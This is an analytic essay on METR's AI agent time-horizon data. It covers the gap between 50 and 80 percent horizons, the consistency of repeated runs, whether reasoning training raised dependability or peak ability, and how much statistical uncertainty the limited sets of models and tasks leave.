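Repeated runs show tasks of similar length are not equally hard for GPT-5. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 were like agent A, with an even chance on every task, six runs would all end the same way on only 3 percent of tasks. The actual share is about two-thirds, so GPT-5 is much closer to agent B.

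However, "every time" means in about six runs, and an agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task will pass all six more than half the time. The tasks that GPT-5 always solves may therefore include many that it would fail once in ten attempts.

The same pattern holds across METR's data, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all passed or all failed in 83 percent of sets of repeated runs. If the chance of success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, and runs were independent, this would happen in about 60 percent of sets. Even 60 percent is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

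They also found that one difficulty score per task isn't enough to explain the agreement. Their more detailed model needed an extra term for runs of the same agent on the same task. Agents seem to have particular strengths and weaknesses, so a task that one agent always fails may be routine for another of similar overall ability.

Runs could also agree because METR launched them in the same batch and a server fault made them all fail. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign of this, although the test was too weak to detect a small effect.

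Consistency can also be measured by requiring several successes in a row. According to Zhao, a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which agents have a 50 percent chance of passing all four of four runs is, on average, about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon. It would be about seven times shorter if the 50 percent horizon were five times the 80 percent horizon, which is typical, and repeated runs of the same task agreed no more often than the task's human completion time predicts.

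### Do errors accumulate at all?

Zhao used repeated runs to test how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a fatal error. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing two runs out of two would then be half its 50 percent horizon. That length would be less than half the horizon if the hazard falls during a task, and more than half if the hazard rises.

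Zhao estimates this length at 60 to 78 percent of the 50 percent horizon for the ten strongest agents on TH1.1, and at 73 to 85 percent for the five strongest on TH1. None of the estimates suggests a falling hazard, and in the main analysis, the 95 percent interval excluded a constant hazard for 14 of the 15.

This is decent evidence against Ord's second view, but weaker evidence that the hazard rises. When Zhao used only TH1.1 tasks that people had timed, none of the ten agents had a hazard that clearly differed from constant. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR has never tested the same task at several lengths, so nobody can check that assumption with its data. An apparently rising hazard could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or only that the difficulty of tasks for agents increases faster than the time they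 take people.

Zhao's estimates can also be used to separate the two causes of the gap. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, its success curve would be a Weibull curve with the shape that Zhao estimated from repeated runs. For GPT-5 on TH1.1, that shape is about 2.2, which gives a ratio of 1.7. Under the same assumption, the ten strongest agents would have ratios between 1.5 and 2.3. Their fitted ratios in the same analysis are between 4 and 10, so most of the gap appears to come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

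### Are 80 percent horizons ten times too long?

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss also relies on differences between tasks to argue that METR greatly overstates 80 percent horizons. Moss used a model from educational testing in which a task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes humans and partly on a random amount that differs from task to task.

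Such a model allows two definitions of 80 percent success. Typical success is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length. Marginal success is its average chance across all tasks of that length.

Suppose there are three kinds of one-hour task. Compared with its odds on an ordinary task, an agent's odds of success are eight times better on an easy one and eight times worse on a hard one:

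| Chance on an ordinary task | On an easy task | On a hard task | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 89% | 11% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 33% | 70% |

At 50 percent, the easy and hard tasks cancel out, so the two definitions give the same horizon. At 80 percent, the hard tasks lower the average success rate to 70 percent, and the tasks have to be shorter to bring it back up to 80. The marginal 80 percent horizon is therefore shorter than the typical one.

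In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a typical 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figures to be roughly typical horizons, and argued that users need the marginal ones because they can't count on getting tasks of average difficulty.

Barry, the statistician whose similar model gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, agreed in the comments that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But like Kwa, he thought METR's method already comes close to it.

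Barry suspected that the two models disagree because Moss's treats researchers' estimates of task length the same as measured times. He recalled hearing that only about 60 percent of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

Kwa expected that correcting for errors in the human times would give the true marginal horizon and lengthen METR's 80 percent horizons, whereas Moss's correction shortened them. Also removing real differences in difficulty would lengthen them further and give the typical horizon.

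Moss had conceded that METR's figure isn't typical success, but doubted that it is marginal success either. The later update added GPT-5.2, results for all of METR's models, and graphs comparing typical and marginal success, but kept the claim that 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Moss also acknowledged that a proper estimate would have to model errors in the human times, and that an estimate from the public data would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

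Barry's argument is stronger. METR can observe marginal success almost directly by averaging results on tasks of similar length. When Barry did roughly this for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate fell to 80 percent at a task length of a little over an hour. Moss's model puts the 80 percent horizon of the leading agents of early 2026 at about six minutes, which Moss himself found rather short.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes is 2.8 times Moss's typical 80 percent horizon. Zhao's estimates for later agents imply lower ratios, from 1.5 to 2.3. Although the two models are very different, under both models the gap would be much smaller if tasks of the same length were equally hard.

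### What a change in the ratio could mean

A rough calculation shows how little the ratio depends on consistency. Suppose that differences between tasks and luck between runs both have a bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale of task length. Their variances then add, and so do the squares of the logarithms of the ratios:

(log₂ R)² = (log₂ R_tasks)² + (log₂ R_runs)²

R is the measured ratio. R_tasks is the ratio the agent would have if it were perfectly consistent, and R_runs is the ratio it would have if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

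If the measured ratio is 5 and R_runs is 1.7 (GPT-5's value), R_tasks is 4.6, so making the agent perfectly consistent would narrow the gap only from 5 to 4.6. With an R_runs of 2.3, the highest among the ten agents, perfect consistency would narrow it to 4. If the ratio fell from 5 to 3 on the same tasks, greater consistency between runs could not be the main reason.

Such a fall in the ratio could mean that the agents' abilities had become more even, so that fewer tasks were unexpectedly hard for them. That would be valuable to users, but it is different from getting the same result on every attempt. With a new set of tasks, the ratio could also fall without any change in the agents, because the tasks were more alike or because METR had measured the human times more accurately.

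A wider gap is not necessarily bad. As Ord pointed out about the Weibull shape, when two agents have the same 50 percent horizon, the one with the flatter curve does worse on short tasks but better on long ones.

The last column of this table, calculated from Zhao's fits for TH1.1, gives the chance that an agent succeeds on a second run of a task if it succeeded on the first, for tasks at its 50 percent horizon. That chance would be 50 percent for agent A and 100 percent for agent B.

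| Agent | Horizon ratio | Chance of repeating a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 83% |
| o3 | 4.6 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.9 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 89% |

The agents with the widest gaps are at least as consistent as those with the narrowest. The differences in the last column are within the margin of error, and the differences in the ratio may also be mostly noise, since a single slope for all agents predicts new results better than a separate slope for each. But the table does not support the idea that a narrow gap indicates consistency. Counting how often agents' repeated runs agree would be a better way to tell whether they have become more consistent.

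## Did training reasoning models make agents more consistent, or only raise their peak ability?

Training reasoning models seems to have both made agents more consistent and raised their peak ability, with the balance depending on the type of task. In repeated runs of the same models before and after reinforcement learning, training mostly made existing ability on mathematics problems more dependable. On tasks with many steps, it also seems to have let agents solve problems they had almost never solved before. Neither effect shows up clearly in the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, which is about 6 on METR's TH1.1 suite for the typical model with or without this training.

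### What each explanation predicts

Benchmark scores usually come from a single attempt at each task, so a score can rise because an agent is more consistent between repeated runs, because its peak ability over many attempts is higher, or both.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of the same length six times each. It always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Training could raise its single-attempt success rate from 50 to 60 percent in two ways. It could raise the agent's chance on the 40 uncertain tasks to 75 percent, which is a gain in consistency. Or it could give the agent an even chance on 20 of the 30 tasks it never solved before, which is a gain in peak ability.

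| | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in six | All six runs agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 69% | 61% |
| More consistent | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| Higher peak ability | 60% | 89% | 42% |

Greater consistency and higher peak ability can produce the same single-attempt score, but repeated runs distinguish them. If an agent only becomes more consistent, the share of tasks it solves at least once hardly changes, and its runs agree more often. If only its peak ability rises, that share rises sharply and its runs agree less often. Training can also do both at once, for example by teaching the agent to reliably solve tasks it could never solve before.

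The horizon ratio is less useful, because consistency can improve without changing it. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each one-hour task, and training turns it into one that always passes half of those tasks and always fails the rest. Its repeated runs on each task would agree far more often, but its overall success rate would still be 50 percent. If training made results more consistent at every task length without changing the success rates, the ratio would not change either.

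Based on the earlier calculation from Zhao's estimates, greater consistency narrows the ratio only slightly, even when the success rates change. Higher peak ability would widen the ratio if the new successes came mostly on long tasks, but would not change it if they came on tasks of all lengths.

### The ratio before and after o1

On TH1.1, the median ratio is 6.4 for the seven models without reasoning training and 6.3 for the thirteen reasoning models, using METR's figures from before its March 2026 correction. Comparing models from the same developer shows more movement. In this table, the gap narrows when the 80 percent horizon grows by the larger factor:

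| Models compared | Suite | Growth of 50% horizon | Growth of 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to o1 | TH1.1 | 6× | 6× |
| o1 to o3 | TH1.1 | 3.2× | 4× |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | TH1.1 | 3.3× | 2.3× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 3× | 4–7× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | TH1.1 | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 3.2× | 2.5× |
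| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1-0528 | TH1 | 1.8× | about 1× |

The ratio between the 80 percent and 50 percent horizons did not change from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. For both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the 80 percent horizon then grew at least as fast as the 50 percent horizon until the spring of 2025, and more slowly than the 50 percent horizon afterward. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw the same pattern in METR's chart of 80 percent horizons, which looked stagnant after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and slowed again after o3.

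Other explanations could account for both the narrowing of the gap at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later widening, so the pattern is not clear evidence that reasoning training first made agents more dependable and later mainly raised their peak ability. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of about 2 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 20 minutes. These were on the flat stretch that inflates the ratio, so some of the narrowing at Claude 3.7 Sonnet may only mean that Anthropic's models had begun to move past that stretch. Much of the later widening comes from how METR fits its curves.

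DeepSeek's V3 and R1-0528 are the closest to a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model and gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning. R1-0528's 50 percent horizon was nearly double V3's, while the 80 percent horizon stayed at about four minutes. This result fits a rise in peak ability without a gain in consistency. However, this is only one pair of models, and R1-0528 came out five months after V3 with other improvements.

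### Faster progress, with several possible causes

Progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated: METR's 50 percent horizon, Epoch's general capabilities index, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, described all three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

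That is good evidence that something important changed in 2024. But it doesn't favor either explanation, because all three measures depend on average success, which rises when either consistency or peak ability improves. Epoch AI did not analyze the 80 percent horizon.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from reasoning training itself. Epoch AI noted that, within a few months, companies gave models more computing power for each answer, used more reinforcement learning late in training, and had models write out their reasoning before answering.

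The agent software also differs between models. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that suits it, and adjusts that software to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. The options include general-purpose software and the developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Better software could make an agent more consistent even with the same model.

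The software used to run the tasks can have a large effect on measured horizons. On the same TH1 tasks, METR measured a 50 percent horizon for GPT-4o of nine minutes with its old system and six minutes with its new one. METR had to run o1-preview on the old system for TH1.1 because OpenAI was retiring the model. So even within one suite, comparing models from before and after reasoning training also involves a difference in software.

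An agent fails a task if it runs out of tokens before finishing. If a task usually takes close to the token limit, the agent will succeed in some runs and fail in others. A larger budget would make its results more consistent without any change in the model. METR checks whether each model had a sufficient budget, which should limit this problem.

Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Companies have concentrated on programming and mathematics, and METR's tasks are largely programming. An agent that has practiced a type of task thousands of times may do it dependably without being dependable elsewhere. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, provides slight evidence of this. It gives models five chances to submit working machine learning code without outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused their training on. Epoch AI found no speed-up in progress on WeirdML, although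 it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

### How agents' failures changed

Kwa and his colleagues at METR also looked at why agents fail. They read 31 randomly chosen failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and gave each failure a main cause. Kwa and colleagues counted:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November version) | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
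| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating failed actions was GPT-4's most common problem, but it fell from 39 percent of failures to 6 percent with o1, a drop too large to be due to chance. Giving up early rose from 26 to 50 percent, a borderline result with so few runs.

The two columns also cover different tasks. Because o1 solved more of the suite, its failures came from harder tasks, where any agent may be more likely to stop early. Giving up can also account for a larger share of failures without happening more often. If an agent fails half as often but gives up in twice as large a share of its failures, it gives up on the same number of tasks.

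The fall in repeated actions could support either explanation. Avoiding loops would make an agent more consistent on tasks where GPT-4 got stuck in only some runs, and would make new tasks solvable where GPT-4 got stuck every time. METR's counts can't separate these cases because they don't include how other runs of the same task ended. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, as well as better reasoning and tool use.

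GPT-4 and o1 came out 13 months apart, so they differ in more than reasoning training. A better test would compare one model before and after further training with reinforcement learning.

### One attempt against many

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They sampled many answers to each problem, in some cases hundreds, and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate, and pass@k for a large k approximates peak ability.

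Reasoning models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its reasoning-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. So training made the models more dependable but slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve at all.

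Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems to check whether a model with hundreds of attempts had just guessed the right number. On one set, the untrained model solved 25 such problems and used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Untrained models also caught up in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer must pass a series of tests.

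Yue and colleagues left open the possibility that reinforcement learning can add ability. They suggested longer training, better exploration, and training in which a model acts over many turns and gets feedback from its environment. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to their title and argues that the order of training problems can determine whether reinforcement learning adds ability. Training over many turns is more relevant to METR's results because METR's agents also work over many turns.

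In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. They gave the trained and untrained versions 64 attempts at each of 300 problems, with up to five rounds of searching. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film.

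| Type of problem | Untrained, solved at least once | Trained, solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Two independent searches | 82 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

On the questions with sequential searches, the two versions were almost tied with one attempt, and the trained version pulled ahead as attempts increased. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning adds ability when a task requires the agent to combine several steps.

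However, the effect is small. On the sequential questions, the trained model gained five problems and lost one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a fifth of the time. Across both kinds of search question, the model gained ten and lost two, which is more convincing but still not strong evidence. The mathematics result does little to settle the dispute, because Zhai and colleagues did not train the model on mathematics.

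Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They tested agents on writing programs, using software tools, querying databases and crossing a simulated frozen lake. On all four benchmarks, trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts grew.

Zhu and colleagues then put both versions of a model with 4 billion parameters in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8 percent of programming situations and 42.8 percent of frozen lake situations, so training had not made its individual steps better in general. After the researchers inserted a mistake, however, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time and went on to finish 38.5 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the untrained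 version.

This fits METR's observation that o1 rarely repeated failed actions. It also suggests why dependability and ability are hard to separate on long tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of equally hard steps, and training raises the agent's chance of getting past each step, including by recovering from a mistake, from 70 to 95 percent:

| Steps in the task | Chance per step | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
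| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70% | 34% | over 99% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | over 99% |
| 20 | 70% | 0.08% | 5% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | over 99% |

On the three-step task, both the trained and untrained agents succeed at least once, so training appears only to have made the agent more consistent. On the 20-step task, the untrained agent almost never succeeds, so the same improvement looks like a new ability. Real tasks are messier, but the example shows how Yue and colleagues could be right about mathematics problems and Zhu and colleagues could also be right about agents.

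The advantage also depends on having enough turns, because an agent needs spare turns to recover from errors. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the trained agents lost much of their lead and sometimes fell behind when the turn limit was tight. METR's fairly generous limits may therefore favor reasoning models more than some real uses would.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones at the top of METR's chart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the pre-reinforcement-learning versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them.

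### Repeated runs across model generations

Outsiders can still run finished models several times and check how often the results agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and working with files, and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench.

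Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. A task counts as 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if two differ. The measure is therefore strict, since a single failure in five costs almost two-thirds of the score for that task.

By this measure, consistency stayed low across all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Reasoning models generally scored higher than others on a broader measure of reliability, which also covers factors such as sensitivity to wording and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. But their reliability improved less than their accuracy, and on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent than other models.

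This is the most direct evidence against the idea that reasoning training made agents more consistent, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where they could. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those models ran at their default settings, which probably made their results vary more.

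An agent that fails every task in every run also gets a perfect score on this measure, and its score falls when it begins to solve some tasks occasionally. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models have more ways of solving a task. Another possible explanation is that the smaller models failed more tasks every time. The results therefore do not rule out that reasoning models became more dependable on tasks that earlier models could sometimes solve. Figures quoted from an early preprint also need some care, because that version contained an error in calculating outcome consistency.

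Several benchmarks from 2026 report how often an agent solves the same task over repeated runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated a Claude Sonnet agent's tasks five times, and *AgentLens* (2026) did the same with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model chosen for its middling ability. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and optimization problems.

| Agent | Runs per task | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
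| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 | 87 | 24 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 31 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 107 | 47 | 14 |

In all three cases, the agent succeeded on every attempt at no more than half of the tasks it could solve. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share fell with difficulty, from 7 of 18 easy tasks to 1 of 11 hard ones. A large gap therefore remains after reasoning training between what agents can do and what they do reliably. These figures can't show whether the training made agents more consistent, because none of the three benchmarks gives comparable results for models from before o1.

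Consistency also varies between developers. On *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery with three runs per problem, the correlation between an agent's repeated results was 0.69 for a Gemini model and 0.66 for a DeepSeek model, but 0.55 for Claude and 0.45 for GPT. The Claude and GPT agents repeated fewer problems, so their figures are less certain.

An agent's overall score can stay stable between runs even when its results on individual tasks vary, because successes and failures on different tasks can cancel out. The Claude Sonnet agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* got varying results on a quarter of its tasks, while its average score hardly changed. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on building and changing web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall score varied by only 0.004 between three runs, compared with about 0.025 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude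 Opus 4.8. The newer model may be more consistent, but a stable overall score is not enough to show it.

### The case for each explanation

The best evidence that training made models more consistent comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared the same models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many.

In Zhao's estimates, most of the newer agents METR tested were somewhat more likely to repeat a success than o3 and Claude Opus 4, which is weak evidence that agents have also become more consistent between runs. But the differences are within the margin of error, and all of these agents are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show what happened when reasoning training began. The only evidence from the horizon ratio is that the gap narrowed briefly between o1 and o3 and at Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

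On agent tasks, comparing one attempt with many can also support the view that training mainly raised peak ability. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, trained agents kept their lead however many attempts the untrained agents had. The low agreement that Rabanser and colleagues measured fits this view too. Claude Opus 4.6 also fits it, because it reliably solved only a few of the long software tasks that it could sometimes solve. Among the ratios, DeepSeek's pair and the widening after o3 support it.

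However, mixed results on the hardest tasks are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. As an agent improves, it may go from never solving a task to sometimes solving it, and then to always solving it. At every stage, it will have mixed results on tasks at the edge of its ability, even if it is becoming more dependable on easier ones.

Comparing success rates on tasks of the same length is a better way to see whether agents have become more dependable. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent chance of completing METR's one-hour tasks. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had about an 80 percent chance on tasks of that length. So training did more than add occasional successes on long tasks, but we can't tell from these two figures how much of the improvement came from greater consistency on tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes solved and how much came from tasks it could never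 solve.

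## How much can so few models and tasks show?

METR's data are good enough to reveal a doubling or halving of the horizon ratio, but probably not a change of 10 or 20 percent. Growth in the horizons themselves is far easier to measure, because the 50 percent horizon doubled more than ten times between 2019 and 2025, while the ratio changed by less than a factor of two, if at all.

### The models

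The 2019–2025 trend in the later version of METR's paper comes from 12 models. Kwa and colleagues also tested four others near the frontier but not on it. By January 2026, METR had TH1 horizons for 33 models, and it re-estimated 14 of them on TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian had TH1.1 results for 26 AIs when they reanalyzed METR's data in October 2026.

Only three of the models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, predate 2023, and they provide all the evidence for the four years before GPT-4. Kwa wrote in his note for METR that the 50 percent trend is nearly the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because a sixfold error is small next to growth of several thousandfold. The same error would matter much more for the ratio between the two horizons. If GPT-2's 80 percent horizon were wrong by a factor of six and its 50 percent horizon were right, its ratio would also be wrong by a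 factor of six.

Of the 23 later models with published TH1.1 horizons, OpenAI made 12, Anthropic nine and Google two. Successive models from one company tend to have similar training, so these 23 provide less information than 23 unrelated models would.

METR's choice of models also limits the evidence. For TH1.1, METR left out some models because they had been far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to change the trend in the longest horizons. That makes sense for the 50 percent trend, but the omissions matter more for the ratio between the 80 and 50 percent horizons, because a mediocre model can be as informative about that ratio as a record holder.

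Looking only at record holders can make the gap appear to widen when it hasn't. Suppose two agents both have a true 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a true 80 percent horizon of 48 minutes, a ratio of 5. METR measures the 80 percent horizons accurately but, by chance, measures the 50 percent horizons as 3 hours for the first agent and 5.5 hours for the second. The second agent becomes the record holder, with an apparent ratio of 6.9. This bias grows as measurements of the 50 percent horizon become noisier, as they did when TH1.1 became too easy for the best models. The rise in the ratio after o3 was clearest among the record holders, so some of it may have come from this bias.

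### The tasks

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, but 66 of them take a person 30 seconds or less. The other 162 take from one minute to 30 hours. That range spans almost 11 doublings, so there are about 15 tasks per doubling.

If an agent reliably solves 80 percent of the tasks of some length and never solves the rest, a random sample of 15 such tasks gives its success rate with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, curves with 50-to-80 percent horizon ratios of 5 and 10 differ by only about 5 points over most of the range. METR's fitted curve gives a more precise estimate than 15 tasks alone because it combines results from all lengths, but this helps only if the curve has roughly the right shape.

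Most of the record 50 percent horizons of 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range where TH1 had even fewer tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 counted just 14. One more success among those 14 tasks raises the success rate on them by 7 points. If the horizon depended on those tasks alone, that could lengthen it from 2 hours to about 2 hours 47 minutes, assuming a typical slope of 0.6.

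Most of the longest tasks have only estimated human completion times. METR timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and on 5 of the 31 in TH1.1. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length could also distort the ratio between the two horizons. If METR overestimated the length of every task above eight hours by 50 percent, the 50 percent horizon of an agent like Claude Opus 4.6 could be up to 50 percent too long. Its 80 percent horizon, at a little over an hour, would change much less. An older model with both horizons below eight hours would be almost unaffected, so the gap would appear to widen from the older model to the newer one.

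Repeated runs don't make up for the shortage of tasks. METR's six runs per task come to more than 1,000 runs for each model, but six runs of the same task usually all pass or all fail. If the correlation between repeated runs were 0.7, six runs would give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Tasks in the same family are also alike. Nguyen and Fithian therefore treated the 79 task families, not the tens of thousands of runs, as the units of evidence when they calculated confidence intervals for their comparisons.

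### How wide the intervals are

METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the original one. For each new dataset, or resample, METR draws task families at random with replacement, so the same family can appear twice and another not at all. It then draws tasks from those families and agent runs from those tasks, and refits the success curve. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval.

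These are some of the intervals for 50 percent horizons. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra and the others from METR's TH1.1 release:

| Model | Suite | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 4.1 |
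| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min – 6 h 51 min | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min – 21 h 8 min | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12.5 |

Adding long tasks made Claude Opus 4.5's interval much narrower on TH1.1. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was so close to the limit of the new suite that its interval was as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's had been on the old one.

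Kwa takes these intervals literally, writing that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In his note for METR, Barry considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of every choice about curves he tested.

The intervals also depend on the assumption that the logistic curve is correct. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* recalculated the 50 percent horizons using mainly tasks of similar length to each candidate horizon. The overall trend was similar, but the intervals were generally somewhat wider. METR's intervals are narrower partly because tasks of very different lengths help determine where the curve crosses 50 percent.

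### Why the trend is more certain than its points

The doubling time can be estimated more precisely than a single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon at 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. That is about 20 percent either way, whereas a single horizon can easily be off by a factor of two.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons because the models share most of the error in their horizon estimates. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and METR may have happened to choose hard ones. If so, every model's horizon is too short. If all of them were 40 percent too short, the whole line on a logarithmic chart would move down by the same amount, but its slope and the doubling time would not change. Models do tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about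 0.73 between the results of different models.

This also helps when comparing two models, though Kwa thought the error bars for such comparisons were only a bit smaller. He saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

Even the trend is very uncertain. Over six years, a doubling time of 240 days gives about 9 doublings, while one of 166 days gives about 13. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data. The curves fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

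Errors shared across models cancel less well in a trend in the ratio. In TH1.1, GPT-4's 80 and 50 percent horizons are 37 seconds and 3.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6's are 70 minutes and 12 hours. A group of unusually hard five-minute tasks would affect GPT-4's ratio much more than Claude Opus 4.6's. Other errors are specific to one model, such as Claude Opus 4.6's failures on very easy tasks. Comparing models with similar horizons on the same tasks would cancel more of the error, but such models are usually only months apart, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

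### Adding uncertainty about the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact when it calculates its intervals. In a November 2026 reanalysis, Ofir Reich (ErnestScribbler on LessWrong) instead allowed for tasks that only a few people had completed, people who had failed, and tasks nobody had completed.

Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons were less robust. Although their confidence intervals widened by only 14 percent, a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

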